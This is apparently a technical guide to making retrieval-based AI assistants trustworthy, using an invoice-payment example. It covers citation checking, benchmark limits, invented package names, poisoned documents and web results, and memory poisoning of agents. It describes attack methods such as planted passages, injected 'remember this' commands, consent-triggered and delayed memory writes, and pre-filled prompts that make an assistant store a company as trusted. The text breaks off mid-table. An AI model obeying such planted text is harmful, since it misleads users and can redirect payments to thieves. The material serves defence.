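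The paper's summary describes up to 57 per cent of citations as lacking faithfulness, but the figure is how often the model cited a doctored document. The share of unfaithful citations in ordinary use could be much lower. An article about penguins that ends with "Emperor penguin" might also look like real evidence to a model. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one model on one dataset, and they assume that adding the phrase did not change how the model reached its answer.

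Their definition suggests a test that any team can run. The team changes the price in a test copy of the contract from €4,900 to €5,300 and asks the question again. If the assistant still answers €4,900 and cites the contract, it did not get the price from the document. Passing the test does not prove that every citation is faithful.

Some systems write the answer first and then search for documents to cite, so the citations cannot show where the answer came from. Citations are more likely to be faithful when the model is given the passages first and cites them as it writes, but this does not guarantee faithfulness, since Command R+ also worked this way.

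### Checking one claim at a time

A claim must make sense by itself before software can check it. "It's €4,900, due in 30 days" contains two claims, and neither identifies the contract. They can be rewritten as "The March contract prices the installation at €4,900" and "The March contract allows 30 days for payment", which a checker can pass or fail separately.

Software should also check that the important claims have citations. In an example from Wallat and colleagues, a model was asked how long a character in a novel was in a coma. Its answer had three citations for the novel's title, which was already in the question, and none for "three months". This answer would score well if the software measured only the share of citations that were correct.

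The test can use an entailment classifier or a general language model as a judge. A classifier is usually smaller and cheaper, and it gives a numerical score, which makes it easy to set a threshold. It may fail on a claim that combines facts from several passages. A general model handles such claims better, but it costs more, may follow instructions hidden in the passage, and can make the same errors as the model it checks. Ordinary code, rather than either judge, should compare figures. It can extract an amount such as €4,900 from the claim and check whether it equals the amount in the passage.

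When a claim fails, the feature has three options:

- **Block it.** The user never sees the claim. This can distort the rest of the answer, for instance if the software deletes an exception and leaves the general rule. It is safer to withhold the whole sentence.
- **Repair it.** The software retrieves more passages or has the model rewrite the claim, then tests it again. After one or two failures it should give up.
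- **Mark it.** The user sees the claim with a warning and the cited passage beside it. The warning should distinguish a claim that has no source from one that its source contradicts.

Repairing an answer can make it vaguer. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, a user asks why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter and is told that the company faced challenges that affected its revenue. This answer passes a grounding check because it contains almost no information. Repaired answers therefore also need a check that they still answer the question.

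For the invoice assistant, marking a failed claim suits most answers because the clerk can read the passage and decide. If the claim is a price or date that would go into a payment proposal, the software should block the proposal.

### How many alarms are right

Suppose the assistant makes 1,000 claims in a month and 3 per cent of them are unsupported. Its checker catches 80 per cent of unsupported claims (its recall) and wrongly flags 5 per cent of supported ones (its false positive rate). It therefore catches 24 of the 30 unsupported claims and misses 6, and it wrongly flags about 49 of the 970 supported claims. The clerk gets about 73 alarms, of which only about a third are correct.

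With p as the share of unsupported claims, r as the recall and f as the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are right is

p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

False alarms outnumber real ones because sound claims are much more common than unsupported ones. Improving the answering model reduces the errors the clerk sees, but it also makes a larger share of the alarms false. If only 10 of 1,000 claims are unsupported, the same checker catches 8 of them and wrongly flags about 50 sound claims. Only about one alarm in seven is then right, which gives the clerk more reason to ignore the warnings.

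Most checkers produce a score, and the team chooses the level at which it triggers an alarm. The table shows what might happen at three levels. The middle row repeats the example above, and the other two use invented but plausible rates.

| Setting | Recall | False positive rate | Caught | Missed | Wrongly flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 50% | 1% | 15 | 15 | 10 | 61% |
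| Middle | 80% | 5% | 24 | 6 | 49 | 33% |
| Strict | 90% | 10% | 27 | 3 | 97 | 22% |

Moving from the lenient to the middle setting catches nine more errors but adds 39 false alarms, or about four for each extra error. Moving from middle to strict catches only three more errors and adds about 49 false alarms, or 16 for each. If the clerk needs a minute to dismiss a false alarm, the strict setting adds 16 minutes of work per extra error caught. That is worthwhile for an error in a contract price but probably not for one in a supplier's opening hours, so the team can use a different threshold for each kind of claim.

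To get realistic rates for these calculations, people need to label a sample of the feature's own claims, including some that the checker passed. The sample has to be large. A thousand labelled claims would contain only about 30 unsupported ones, and if the checker caught 24 of those, its true recall could be anywhere from roughly 60 to 90 per cent.

### What the FACTS scores measure

FACTS is a set of four Google benchmarks for factual accuracy. They test answers about images, answers from memory, answers found by web search, and answers grounded in a supplied document. Cheng and colleagues report the following scores, in per cent, for some of the 15 models. The overall score is the average of the four.

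| Model | Overall | Grounding | Images | Memory | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8 | 69.0 | 46.1 | 76.4 | 83.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.1 | 74.2 | 46.9 | 63.2 | 63.9 |
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 69.6 | 44.1 | 55.8 | 77.7 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 51.3 | 62.1 | 39.2 | 30.6 | 73.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.4 | 69.9 | 41.0 | 30.7 | 60.0 |

For a feature that answers from a company's documents, the grounding score matters most. Gemini 3 Pro leads overall because it answers well from memory and with search, but its grounding score is no better than that of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is 18 points behind overall.

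In the grounding test, a model receives a document of up to 32,000 tokens and a request such as a summary, with instructions to use only that document. Two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, decide whether the answer is grounded. They fail any answer that contains even one unsupported claim or is too vague to meet the request. The score is the average of the two judges' pass rates.

If an answer makes ten claims, each with an independent 3 per cent chance of being unsupported, the probability that all ten are supported is 0.97¹⁰, or about 74 per cent. A score of 74 per cent can therefore mean that about 3 per cent of the model's claims are unsupported, rather than a quarter.

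The judges' own mistakes affect the scores more. Cheng and colleagues compared them with human ratings of 320 answers. Their published rates imply the following counts:

| Judge | Ungrounded answers caught | Grounded answers wrongly failed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46 of 68 | 69 of 252 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33 of 68 | 42 of 252 |

About a fifth of the answers were ungrounded, but more than half of the answers each judge flagged as ungrounded were in fact grounded. At these error rates, a model whose answers were all grounded would score only about 78 per cent. The true maximum score is uncertain, because the sample is small and a judge's error rates may differ from model to model. Still, small differences near the top of the ranking are weak evidence that one model is better grounded than another. Both judges also belong to model families that they rank, and models tend to favour their own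 output. Using two judges reduces this bias but may not remove it.

Ranking by accuracy also rewards guessing. On the memory test, OpenAI's o3 answered 57.0 per cent of questions correctly and GPT-5 55.7 per cent. But o3 almost never declined to answer, so it was wrong on about 41 per cent of the questions, compared with 31 per cent for GPT-5. GPT-5's behaviour is better for an assistant that handles payments.

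The grounding test also leaves out much of what the invoice assistant does. Its designers avoided requests that need mathematics, logical reasoning or expert knowledge, and they scored answers against the document whether or not the document was true. A high score is a reason to include a model in a trial that uses the company's own contracts, checks the totals and includes some deliberately conflicting documents.

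### Exact lookup for actions

Retrieval commonly uses semantic similarity. Software turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists, and then finds the closest match. This is useful for finding a contract from a loosely worded question but dangerous for identifiers, because two account numbers that differ by one digit look nearly the same, and "Keller Bau" may match "Keller Baustoffe", a different company.

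When the system takes an action, it should therefore use similarity only to suggest candidates. Ordinary software then looks up the exact identifier in an authoritative record, one that the company controls and the model cannot change. It may use fixed rules to ignore differences such as spaces in an account number. If it finds no match, or more than one, it stops and asks a person.

| Detail | Authoritative record | What a weaker check would let through |
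|---|---|---|
| Account number | Supplier's record, confirmed by phone | A real account that belongs to a thief |
| Email recipient | Address in the supplier's record | A similar address at a lookalike domain |
| Price | Company's own purchase order | Any price printed on the invoice |
| Software package | Company's list of approved packages | Any package that exists in a public registry |

The purchase order is needed because a contract on file may have come from the supplier or an impostor. When the company agrees a price, an employee should enter it in the purchasing system. Software can then compare the invoice's €9,400 with the agreed €4,900 and hold the payment, without asking a model whether the two documents seem consistent.

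### Invented package names

Software packages give the best evidence of what happens without an authoritative record. A package is reusable code that programmers download from a public registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. Anyone can publish one, and installing it can run its author's code on the programmer's machine. When a coding assistant invents a package name, an attacker can publish malicious code under that name, a practice known as slopsquatting.

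Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, measured how often models invent package names. They gave 16 models programming tasks based on Stack Overflow questions and descriptions of popular packages, and collected 576,000 code samples. They took package names from the installation commands in the output, and also asked each model which packages its code and the original task required. Of the 2.23 million names, 19.7 per cent were not in the package registries. The rate averaged 5.2 per cent for commercial models and 21.7 per cent for open ones.

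An attacker needs invented names that recur, so the researchers took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each ten more times. The same name appeared all ten times in 43 per cent of cases and never reappeared in 39 per cent. Attackers can therefore find useful names by asking ordinary programming questions and noting which invented names recur. A check for misspellings would miss most of these names. Almost half of the invented Python names differed from the nearest real name by at least six characters.

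Spracklen and colleagues tried several ways to reduce the problem in two open models. The figures are the percentages of package names that each model invented.

| Method | DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | CodeLlama 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 16.1 | 26.3 |
| Retrieve descriptions of real packages first | 12.2 | 13.4 |
| Ask the model to check its own names | 13.0 | 25.5 |
| Retrain the model on valid examples | 2.7 | 10.3 |
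| All three | 2.4 | 9.3 |

Retraining worked best but made the models' code worse. DeepSeek's success rate on a standard programming test fell from 51.4 to 25.3 per cent, and CodeLlama's fell from 19.6 to 16.4 per cent. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) also found that retrieval helped, reducing the hallucination rate in Python from 24.7 to 11.5 per cent across eight models, some of them very small. Three of the methods it tested for changing how a model picks its words led to higher hallucination rates than no defence.

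Newer models still invent package names. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) repeated the study on five leading 2026 models and found that they invented 3.6 to 5.0 per cent of the packages they mentioned, about the same as the commercial models of 2024. The gap between commercial and open models had disappeared. All five models had 104 invented names in common, which an attacker could use against customers of any of them.

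These rates are hard to measure because valid names can be mistaken for invented ones. An earlier version of *The Range Shrinks* listed 127 shared names, but 26 came from correct code in which a package's name differs from the name used to load it. In the 2026 comparison of defences, counting Python's built-in modules as inventions would have raised the basic rate from 24.7 to 32.3 per cent. A checker that made the same mistakes would flag a lot of correct code.

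#### Why checking that a package exists is not enough

Looking up a package name in the public registry stops a model from using a package that nobody has published, but it does not stop an attacker who publishes the package first. Spracklen and colleagues rejected this defence for that reason.

A harmless package can also be the wrong one. Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, looked up four package names that a research paper had given as examples of invented ones, and found all four on PyPI. One was tabula, which a model may suggest for extracting tables from PDF files. The right package for that is tabula-py. The tabula package formats text tables and was last released in 2012.

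Checking the package's age helps a little. In its measurements, *Importing Phantoms* (2025) counts a name as invented if it was first registered after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data ends. A company could use the same rule to hold new packages for review. This would catch many names that attackers registered after seeing a model suggest them, but it would miss tabula and delay some genuine new packages.

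Package names invented by models have reached real projects. The researcher Bar Lanyado published an empty package called huggingface-cli, a name that models often suggested by mistake. According to the security company Aikido, it was downloaded more than 30,000 times in three months, and Alibaba had copied the mistaken install command into the instructions for one of its public projects. In January 2026, Aikido's Charlie Eriksen registered react-codeshift, apparently a blend of two real names, before an attacker could. References to it had spread to 237 code repositories on GitHub, according to Mynavi News' *AIが「存在しないパッケージ」を推薦、20万種類超を確認 新たな攻撃の入口に* (2026). People or agents downloaded the package after he registered it.

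There is less evidence of actual attacks. Root.cz's *Pětina balíčků nabízených AI neexistuje. Útočníci je vytvoří a doplní malwarem* describes PhantomRaven, which came to light in October 2025, as one of the first large campaigns researchers have linked to invented names. *The Range Shrinks* found that about 1 per cent of its invented names had been registered within six months. At least 23 of the names its models suggested had previously hosted malware, and one invented name began hosting malware after the tests. Most invented names therefore remain unregistered, but a single malicious package may be enough to compromise a machine if a coding agent installs packages without supervision.

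The problem extends to other identifiers, such as the web addresses that identify packages in the Go language. *Secure or Suspect?* (2025) found that more than half of the GitHub addresses generated by the models it tested did not exist. *PackMonitor* (2026) takes another approach, monitoring package names as the model generates them. This can prevent invented names, but a name chosen from a list of real packages may still be the wrong one.

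A list of approved packages deals with both problems. Spracklen and colleagues call such lists blunt and say they need constant upkeep. That is a fair objection for a public coding assistant with millions of users, but a company that uses a few hundred packages can keep its list current. If an agent asks for a package that is not on the list, the installation stops until a person has checked the package's publisher, its history and what it does. The agent must not be able to add names to the list, because it could then approve a package name it had invented.

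## Keeping planted documents out of the source collection

Like a list of approved packages, the documents an AI feature answers from protect a company only if attackers cannot add to them. Suppose suppliers can upload drawings to a shared project folder, and a connector (software that copies files between systems) adds everything in the folder to the invoice assistant's collection. A fraudster uploads a short guide to supplier payments, in which he tells staff to confirm a new account number by replying to the supplier's email. When a clerk later asks how to confirm a change of account, the assistant finds the guide, repeats its advice and cites it correctly.

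The guide, like a forged letter, passes claim checking and contains little that an injection detector would flag. If the clerk follows its advice, nobody phones the supplier, and the thief's account number goes into the supplier's record as confirmed.

### How a planted passage reaches the answer

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) sets out two conditions that a planted passage must meet for an attack to work. The retrieval software must select the passage for the attacker's target question, and the passage must then lead the model to the attacker's answer. A passage that only repeats the question may be retrieved, but it gives the model nothing to answer with.

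A large collection offers little protection, because the model receives only the few passages that best match the question. With five planted texts per question, the attack succeeded about 90 per cent of the time. On one set of questions, the success rate reached 97 per cent against a collection of 2.7 million genuine texts, although the attacker could not read the collection or query the model or the retrieval software. Zou and colleagues tried several defences, including paraphrasing and a filter for improbable wording, and found them insufficient. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a later attack that needs only one planted text per question.

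Many working systems are harder to attack than the ones in these early tests. They split documents into short chunks before indexing them, and a second model, called a reranker, reads the best matches and reorders them by how well they answer the question. Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, measured the difference with six language models and three sets of questions:

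| Attack | Success with retrieval only | Success with chunking and reranking |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 84–93% | 12–17% |
| Attack adapted to chunking and reranking | 90–96% | 89–96% |

Chunking can break up a planted argument, and rerankers prefer passages that answer the question on their own. An attacker who knows this can write documents to suit both steps. An attack adapted in this way still succeeded 65 to 86 per cent of the time against four published defences, which did not include RobustRAG, described below. The main version of the attack assumes that the attacker has open models similar to those in the target system, which is plausible for common products. Chunking and reranking are useful against attackers who reuse old methods, but a team should not count them as a security control.

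### Manipulated web search

When a feature searches the live web, anyone can add to its source collection. In February 2026 the BBC reporter Thomas Germain described spending 20 minutes writing an article, which he posted on his own website, that declared him the champion hot-dog eater among technology journalists. According to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026), ChatGPT and Google's Gemini and AI Overviews were repeating the claim within a day, but Anthropic's Claude was not.

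This is one anecdote, on a topic that is easy to manipulate. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that hardly anyone searches for hot-dog-eating journalists, so a single page can dominate the results. Business questions can be just as obscure. For example, there may be very few genuine pages about a small supplier's change of bank.

In a controlled test described in *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) generated four imaginary worlds with 15,476 articles on 77 websites, and wrote 587 questions that a model could not answer from its training. Agents could search and read for up to 100 rounds. In half the runs, the researchers placed one plausible false article at the top of the first search results and left all the true articles available.

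With the false article present, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1 to 18.2 per cent, o3's from 48.4 to 16.7 and GPT-4o's from 27.2 to 3.8. The agents hardly searched any further, with GPT-5 averaging 6.6 tool calls per question, compared with 6.5 without the article. They also remained confident in their wrong answers. People using the same search tool scored 98 per cent without the false article and 93 per cent with it, which shows that the evidence was sufficient to answer the questions, although the sample was small and covered only one world.

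All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and their prompt included no advice about checking sources. Newer or better-instructed agents may do better. Shah and Ozgur tested a false article only at the top of the results, so its effect further down is unknown.

### Controlling the collection

The easiest defences to implement keep planted documents out of the index or limit who sees them. None is specific to language models. OWASP's *AI Exchange* notes that data poisoning and the security of data pipelines also matter for data warehouses and reporting systems.

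To control who can add documents, the team lists every connector and checks who can write to the location each one copies from. Every supplier can write to the shared project folder, so the connector should skip that folder or put its contents in a separate collection that the assistant uses only for questions about drawings. An employee should approve any document that sets rules for staff. The software should record who added each document, when, and through which connector, so that staff can remove everything a compromised account added. These controls do not stop an insider who has permission to add documents.

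Restricting the collection leaves the assistant able to answer fewer questions. If the only copy of a delivery schedule is in an excluded folder, for example, the assistant has to abstain. A team can measure this loss by running the same test questions on the full and the restricted collection and counting those answered correctly only with the full one.

**Each passage should keep its source's permissions.** When software splits a file into chunks, it should attach to each chunk the list of people who may read the original. It applies the list before retrieving anything, so the model never receives a passage the user could not open. This mainly prevents leaks. SC Media warns that leaks can occur when several groups of users share one index, and that contradictory data from different sources can also produce wrong answers. Keeping permissions also limits poisoning, since a document planted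 in one team's folder can mislead only that team. However, some users will get poorer answers than others, and the software must update the index whenever permissions change, or it will hide documents from people who need them.

**The index should have separate read and write accounts.** The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, describes access control for every read and write to the vector database that holds the index. The answering service only needs read access. If it can also write, an attacker may be able to use an injected instruction to plant a document that misleads later users. A separate ingestion service that never takes requests from the model should do the writing. Separating the accounts does not reduce accuracy.

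### Preferring authoritative and independent sources

Some planted documents will get through, and nobody can keep them off the open web, so the next step is to decide which sources to trust more. For company rules, the finance manual should outrank anything in a project folder, however closely the folder's text matches the question. For a supplier's address, the supplier's website should outrank a directory.

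Researchers disagree about whether a search engine's ranking can serve as such a signal. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) argues that it can, because search companies have spent more than two decades fighting attempts to manipulate results. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) treats both rank and date as things an attacker can manipulate. The hot-dog article supports the second view for obscure topics, where an attacker has little competition. A company is in a better position with its own documents because it can rank them by who is allowed to edit each one.

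Ranking sources by authority is less accurate when the authoritative source is out of date. If the manual still lists last year's approval limit and a recent memo has the new one, the assistant will give the old limit, so the manual's owner has to keep it current.

The software can also require two independent sources for a claim that could cause serious harm. In *Synthetic Web*, several articles supported each true claim, while the false claim usually appeared in only one. Shah and Ozgur suggest requiring corroboration but did not test it. Since their agents rarely looked for a second source unprompted, ordinary software should count the sources and withhold the answer if there are too few. Two websites that carry the same press release count as one source, as do two chunks of one file. The rule makes the assistant slower and blocks every true claim that has only one source.

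### Answering from each passage separately

An ordinary feature puts all the retrieved passages into one prompt, where a single planted passage can sway the whole answer. RobustRAG, the defence that Xiang and colleagues introduced, works differently:

1. The model answers the question from each passage alone, or says that the passage does not contain an answer.
2. Software combines the separate answers by a method that limits how much any one of them can contribute.

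For multiple-choice questions, the software simply counts votes. Let k′ be the number of planted passages. If v₁ and v₂ are the votes for the most and second most popular answers among the genuine passages, the most popular answer is certain to win when

v₁ − v₂ > k′

The attacker can add at most k′ votes to the runner-up, which is not enough to overtake the leading answer. The guarantee holds whatever the planted passages contain, even if the attacker knows how the defence works. It protects the answer that most of the genuine passages give, whether or not that answer is correct.

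Suppose the clerk asks how to confirm a new account number, and retrieval returns ten passages, two of them planted. The correct answer is to phone the supplier, but some genuine passages still contain an outdated company rule to ask for a letter. The fraudster can forge both emails and letters, so an answer recommending either would suit him.

| Genuine passages: phone | Genuine: letter | Genuine: no answer | Planted | Result |
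|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 2 | 2 for email | Phone wins 6–2 |
| 3 | 0 | 5 | 2 for email | Phone wins 3–2 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 for letter | Letter wins 5–4 |
| 1 | 0 | 7 | 2 for email | Email wins 2–1 |

In the third row, most of the passages that answer the question are genuine, but they disagree, so the fraudster only has to support the ones that are wrong. In the last row, only one passage contains the true answer, so two planted ones outnumber it. Xiang and colleagues think no defence at this stage can handle such cases, because useful genuine passages have to outnumber planted ones.

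The assistant cannot tell which passages are genuine, but it can be set to abstain unless the winning answer's lead over every rival is greater than the number of planted passages the team wants to withstand. With a limit of two, the assistant answers in the first row and abstains in the other three. This prevents both wrong answers but also loses the correct answer in the second row.

A planted file split into five chunks could count as five votes, so each document should get only one. The vote also depends on genuine passages reaching the top ten, and an attacker might flood the collection with irrelevant text to push them out. *RAGuard* (2026), another defence against planted facts, explicitly excludes such flooding from its scope, along with hidden instructions and attempts to sway opinions on questions with no single answer. A team that buys a defence should ask for a similar list of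 the attacks it doesn't cover.

#### What it costs

Free-text answers are harder to count, because "phone them" and "call the supplier" mean the same thing. One version of RobustRAG therefore counts keywords and has the model write a final answer from the common ones. Another combines the model's predictions for each next word. In tests with one planted passage among ten, Xiang and colleagues could guarantee a correct result for 69 to 71 per cent of multiple-choice questions, but only 26 to 38 per cent of those with short free-text answers. RobustRAG did better than its guarantee against actual attacks, which succeeded at most 15 per cent of the time.

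Without an attack, RobustRAG was about as accurate as ordinary retrieval on most short questions, and the largest drop was 7 percentage points. Performance fell more on longer texts. Llama 2's score for writing biographies dropped from 71.8 to 62.2 with the keyword version. Answers took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long. The tests did not cover questions that require facts from several passages, and RobustRAG is likely to fail on those because it answers from each passage separately.

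*ReliabilityRAG* reduces the loss. It also gets a separate answer from each passage, but then uses a classifier to find answers that contradict each other. It keeps the largest set of passages without contradictions, preferring higher-ranked passages if two sets are the same size. The model then answers from the full text of those passages. Shen and colleagues compared the methods using GPT-4o-mini and ten passages. In each cell, the first score is without an attack and the second is with a hostile instruction in the top-ranked passage.

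| Method | RealtimeQA (news questions) | Natural Questions | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 77 / 49 | 66.6 / 31.2 | 81 / 65.6 |
| RobustRAG, keyword version | 71 / 68 | 60.4 / 57.6 | 61.2 / 60.4 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 76 / 70 | 66 / 59.6 | 80.1 / 77.9 |

In Shen and colleagues' tests, RobustRAG loses about 6 points on short questions, more than Xiang and colleagues usually found. The two groups used different models and scoring methods, and Shen and colleagues were testing a rival to their own design, so a team should measure the loss on its own questions.

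ReliabilityRAG's guarantee requires that no more than a fifth of the passages are planted, that every genuine passage is relevant, that the classifier makes few errors, and that the number of passages is large. The last row of the voting example meets the first condition, with two planted passages out of ten, but not the second, because seven genuine passages contain no answer. Once the software drops those seven, two of the remaining three are planted, and they form the largest set that agrees.

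That row probably describes the usual case inside a company, where a rule or a price tends to appear in one official document. Voting suits facts that many independent websites report. For the clerk's question, the assistant should answer only from the finance manual, and only the finance department should be able to edit that manual.

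## Deciding what an agent may write to memory

An agent's memory usually has no owner who approves each change. The agent adds entries while it works, often from text that strangers sent, and uses them weeks later as if they were its own knowledge. Memory poisoning means causing an agent to store false or hostile content that affects later sessions. An attacker only has to get this content into memory once, whereas an ordinary prompt injection has to be in the model's input every time it takes effect.

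The main defence is a write gate, a check that decides whether to store a proposed memory, hold it for review or refuse it. To design one, a team has to know what its agent stores and what causes it to store something.

### Three types of memory and four ways in

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, divide an agent's long-term memory into three types:

- **Factual memory** holds statements about the user or the world, for instance that a supplier bills in euros.
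- **Experience memory** holds past actions and their results, for instance that the assistant once found a missing invoice in the spam folder.
- **Procedural memory** holds instructions for the agent to reuse, such as the steps for matching an invoice to a purchase order. It is the most dangerous type to poison because the agent carries out what it finds there.

Entries reach memory through four write channels, each of which lacks a check:

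| Channel | What starts the write | What decides the content | Missing check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction | Text that tells the agent to remember something | The instruction | Whether the user gave the instruction |
| Standing policy in the system prompt | Any content that seems to fit a rule such as "save important information" | The model's judgement | A precise list of what the agent may store |
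| Compaction | A session ends or reaches a size limit, and the model condenses it | The model's summary | A filter that keeps untrusted text out of the summary |
| Completed task | The agent notices that it has done something reusable | The model's account of its own steps | An inspection of the procedure before it is saved |

The explicit channel is vulnerable to ordinary prompt injection. An email can tell the agent to remember that the user prefers to skip a security check, and the agent may store this as the user's own preference. A subtler attack tells the agent to store the entry once the user says "yes", so the user triggers the write by agreeing to a harmless question from the agent.

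If an agent has a standing policy of saving whatever looks useful, an attacker can plant false memories without giving it any instruction. For example, the agent may save a false company rule that a document states in ordinary language. The attacker can also supply an invented record of a past success, which the agent stores as experience and later imitates.

Length triggers compaction, so an attacker can send enough text to start it while a false claim is still in the model's input. Repeating the claim in different words makes it look important, so the summary is more likely to include it.

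When an agent saves a completed task as a procedure, it can save a hostile step along with the steps that work. Some agents revise their procedures after each use and treat every step that ran without an error as proven. Later steps may come to depend on the hostile one, which makes it harder to remove.

### What MPBench found

Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 attacks and 2,997 harmless cases. They tested two agents with their default settings: OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, and HERMES, an agent from Nous Research that writes its own procedures. Both ran on GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI.

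Each test has two sessions. In the first, the agent does an ordinary task, such as summarising a document, using material that contains the attacker's text. The researchers then look for the attacker's instruction in the agent's memory. The attack success rate is the share of tests in which they find it. In the second session, the user asks a related question. The retrieval success rate is the share of stored entries that influence the agent's actions or answers in that session. A language model makes both judgements, and the researchers checked a sample by hand.

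The attack success rate averaged 50.46 per cent across the two agents, and the retrieval success rate averaged 41.05 per cent. The agents' results differed so much that these averages describe neither agent. The figures in the table are percentages.

| Attack | Channel | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: used later, if stored | HERMES: stored | HERMES: used later, if stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
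| Direct command to remember | Explicit instruction | 18 | 44 | 43 | 86 |
| Command that waits for the user's "yes" | Explicit instruction | 68 | 14 | 76 | 93 |
| Repeated claim | Compaction | 45 | 11 | 85 | 70 |
| Plausible false fact | Standing policy | 8 | 6 | 65 | 42 |
| Invented past success | Standing policy | 32 | 12 | 73 | 35 |
| Hostile step in a procedure | Completed task | n/a | n/a | 58 | 62 |
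| Average | | 34 | 17 | 67 | 65 |

An attack does harm only if the agent both stores the entry and uses it. Multiplying the storage rate by the use rate for each attack and averaging the results gives about 5 per cent for OpenClaw and 43 per cent for HERMES.

HERMES has a looser policy than OpenClaw on what to save, and its compaction limit is only 2,200 characters. It also places its saved memory in the system prompt at the start of every session, while OpenClaw reads memory only when the agent searches for it. Dash and colleagues conclude that the more freely an agent uses its memory, the easier the agent is to poison. That is plausible, but they compared two whole agents rather than varying one setting at a time, so the test cannot show how much each difference matters.

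On OpenClaw, the command that depended on the user replying "yes" got into memory almost four times as often as the direct command, probably because the agent took the reply as permission. Software should therefore accept a "yes" as consent only if the question showed the user the exact entry.

The rates could be quite different in a real product. The researchers tested only one model, and a stronger one might resist more attacks. But in the email, Slack and web cases they put the hostile text in a block labelled as untrusted. Many real agents would not have that label, so attacks on them could succeed more often.

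They also tested four existing defences against prompt injection, first as published and then, for three of them, after retraining or adapting them to memory attacks:

| Defence | Attacks caught | Harmless cases flagged | Attacks caught after adaptation | Harmless cases flagged after adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 38% | 0.3% | 48% | 5% |
| DataFilter | 23% | 53% | not reported | not reported |
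| CommandSans | 52% | 45% | 61% | 9% |
| PromptArmor | 68% | 1% | 62% | 3% |

PromptArmor has by far the best balance, but it uses a 70-billion-parameter model and still missed a third of the attacks, including most of those that contained no command.

### Companies that plant recommendations

Businesses are already trying to write to the memory of other people's AI assistants. Microsoft (2026), in *Manipulating AI memory for profit*, calls this AI Recommendation Poisoning. A "Summarize with AI" button on a website opens the visitor's own assistant with a prompt already filled in, which asks for a summary and also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source.

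Microsoft's researchers reviewed links in email traffic for 60 days and found over 50 different prompts of this kind. They came from 31 real businesses, including a security vendor, in 14 industries such as health, finance and legal services. Free website plug-ins generate the buttons, so a company needs no technical skill to add them.

Microsoft showed that the method can work. In its demonstration with an invented website, a click added the site to an assistant's stored memories as a trusted source, which corresponds to MPBench's first measure. Microsoft's figures are counts of attempts, and it did not report a success rate for the prompts it found or a real case in which one changed a later recommendation. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour people had reported earlier.

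These buttons also create a problem for any system that trusts what the user types. They put the company's text in the user's input box, so software may label it as the user's request. The software should label pre-filled text as untrusted, even after the user presses Enter, because few people will read a long prompt before sending it.

### An attack that waits

In a June 2026 post on memory security, Microsoft describes a slower attack. A user opens a shared document that contains hidden instructions. The assistant processes the document and does nothing unusual. Days later, a message in an unrelated conversation triggers the instructions, and the assistant saves the attacker's chosen content to its memory. From then on, the attacker receives updates to the user's schedule.

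Microsoft calls the scenario hypothetical, but it is based on cases that Johann Rehberger and two other researchers reported to the company's security team. Because of the delay, any check that looks only at the latest message will miss the hostile text, which was in a document from the previous week. The delay also makes the leak harder to investigate, since nobody is likely to connect it with that document.

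The same post sets out five principles for memory:

- Establish the user's intent and the content's origin before storing anything.
- Enforce boundaries with ordinary software, because instructions to a model are not a reliable barrier.
- Assess each memory again when retrieving it.
- Give security staff a full record of what changed, when, why and from what source.
- Let users see, edit and delete what the system remembers.

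These are design goals, and the post gives no measurements of how well Microsoft's products meet them.

### Building the write gate

The gate is ordinary software between the model and the memory store. The model can write an entry only by proposing it to the gate. For each proposal, the gate takes six steps.

1. **Check the user's intent.** The gate looks for a request to store the entry in something the user actually typed. Microsoft's Copilot runs a similar check, called Task Adherence, on every explicit memory write, comparing the model's tool call with what the user wanted. Entries from a standing policy, compaction or a completed task have no such request behind them, so the gate should not treat them as the user's wishes.

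2. **Attach a source label.** Software applies the lowest-trust rule to everything that was in the model's input when it proposed the entry, including documents from earlier in the conversation and any memories it had read. The model must not choose the label, because hostile text could tell it which one to choose.

3. **Check the type and schema.** A schema is a fixed form that lists the permitted fields and values. The invoice assistant might be allowed to remember a supplier's billing currency, chosen from a list of codes, and its usual language. A currency code leaves no room for an instruction. The schema has no field for account numbers, approval limits or payment rules, and the assistant cannot save procedures at all.

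4. **Screen the content.** A detector looks for commands, links and phrases such as "from now on". It will catch careless attacks but few plain false statements. Microsoft's classifiers strip malicious text and let the rest through. For a payment assistant it is safer to hold the whole entry, since the remaining text has the same author.

5. **Hold the entry or ask for confirmation.** Untrusted entries that could cause harm go into quarantine, a separate store that the agent cannot read. A person sees the exact entry with its source and decides. The gate can store harmless entries at once, but it keeps the untrusted label on them.

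6. **Log the decision.** The log records the proposed entry, its sources, the outcome and the name of anyone who approved it. It should also include refusals, because several refused entries about one supplier may be the first sign of fraud.

Suppose the clerk asks for a summary of the morning's mail. One email appears to come from Keller Bau and announces a new bank account. The model summarises the mail and also proposes a memory: "Keller Bau has a new bank account", followed by the number.

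| Step | Result |
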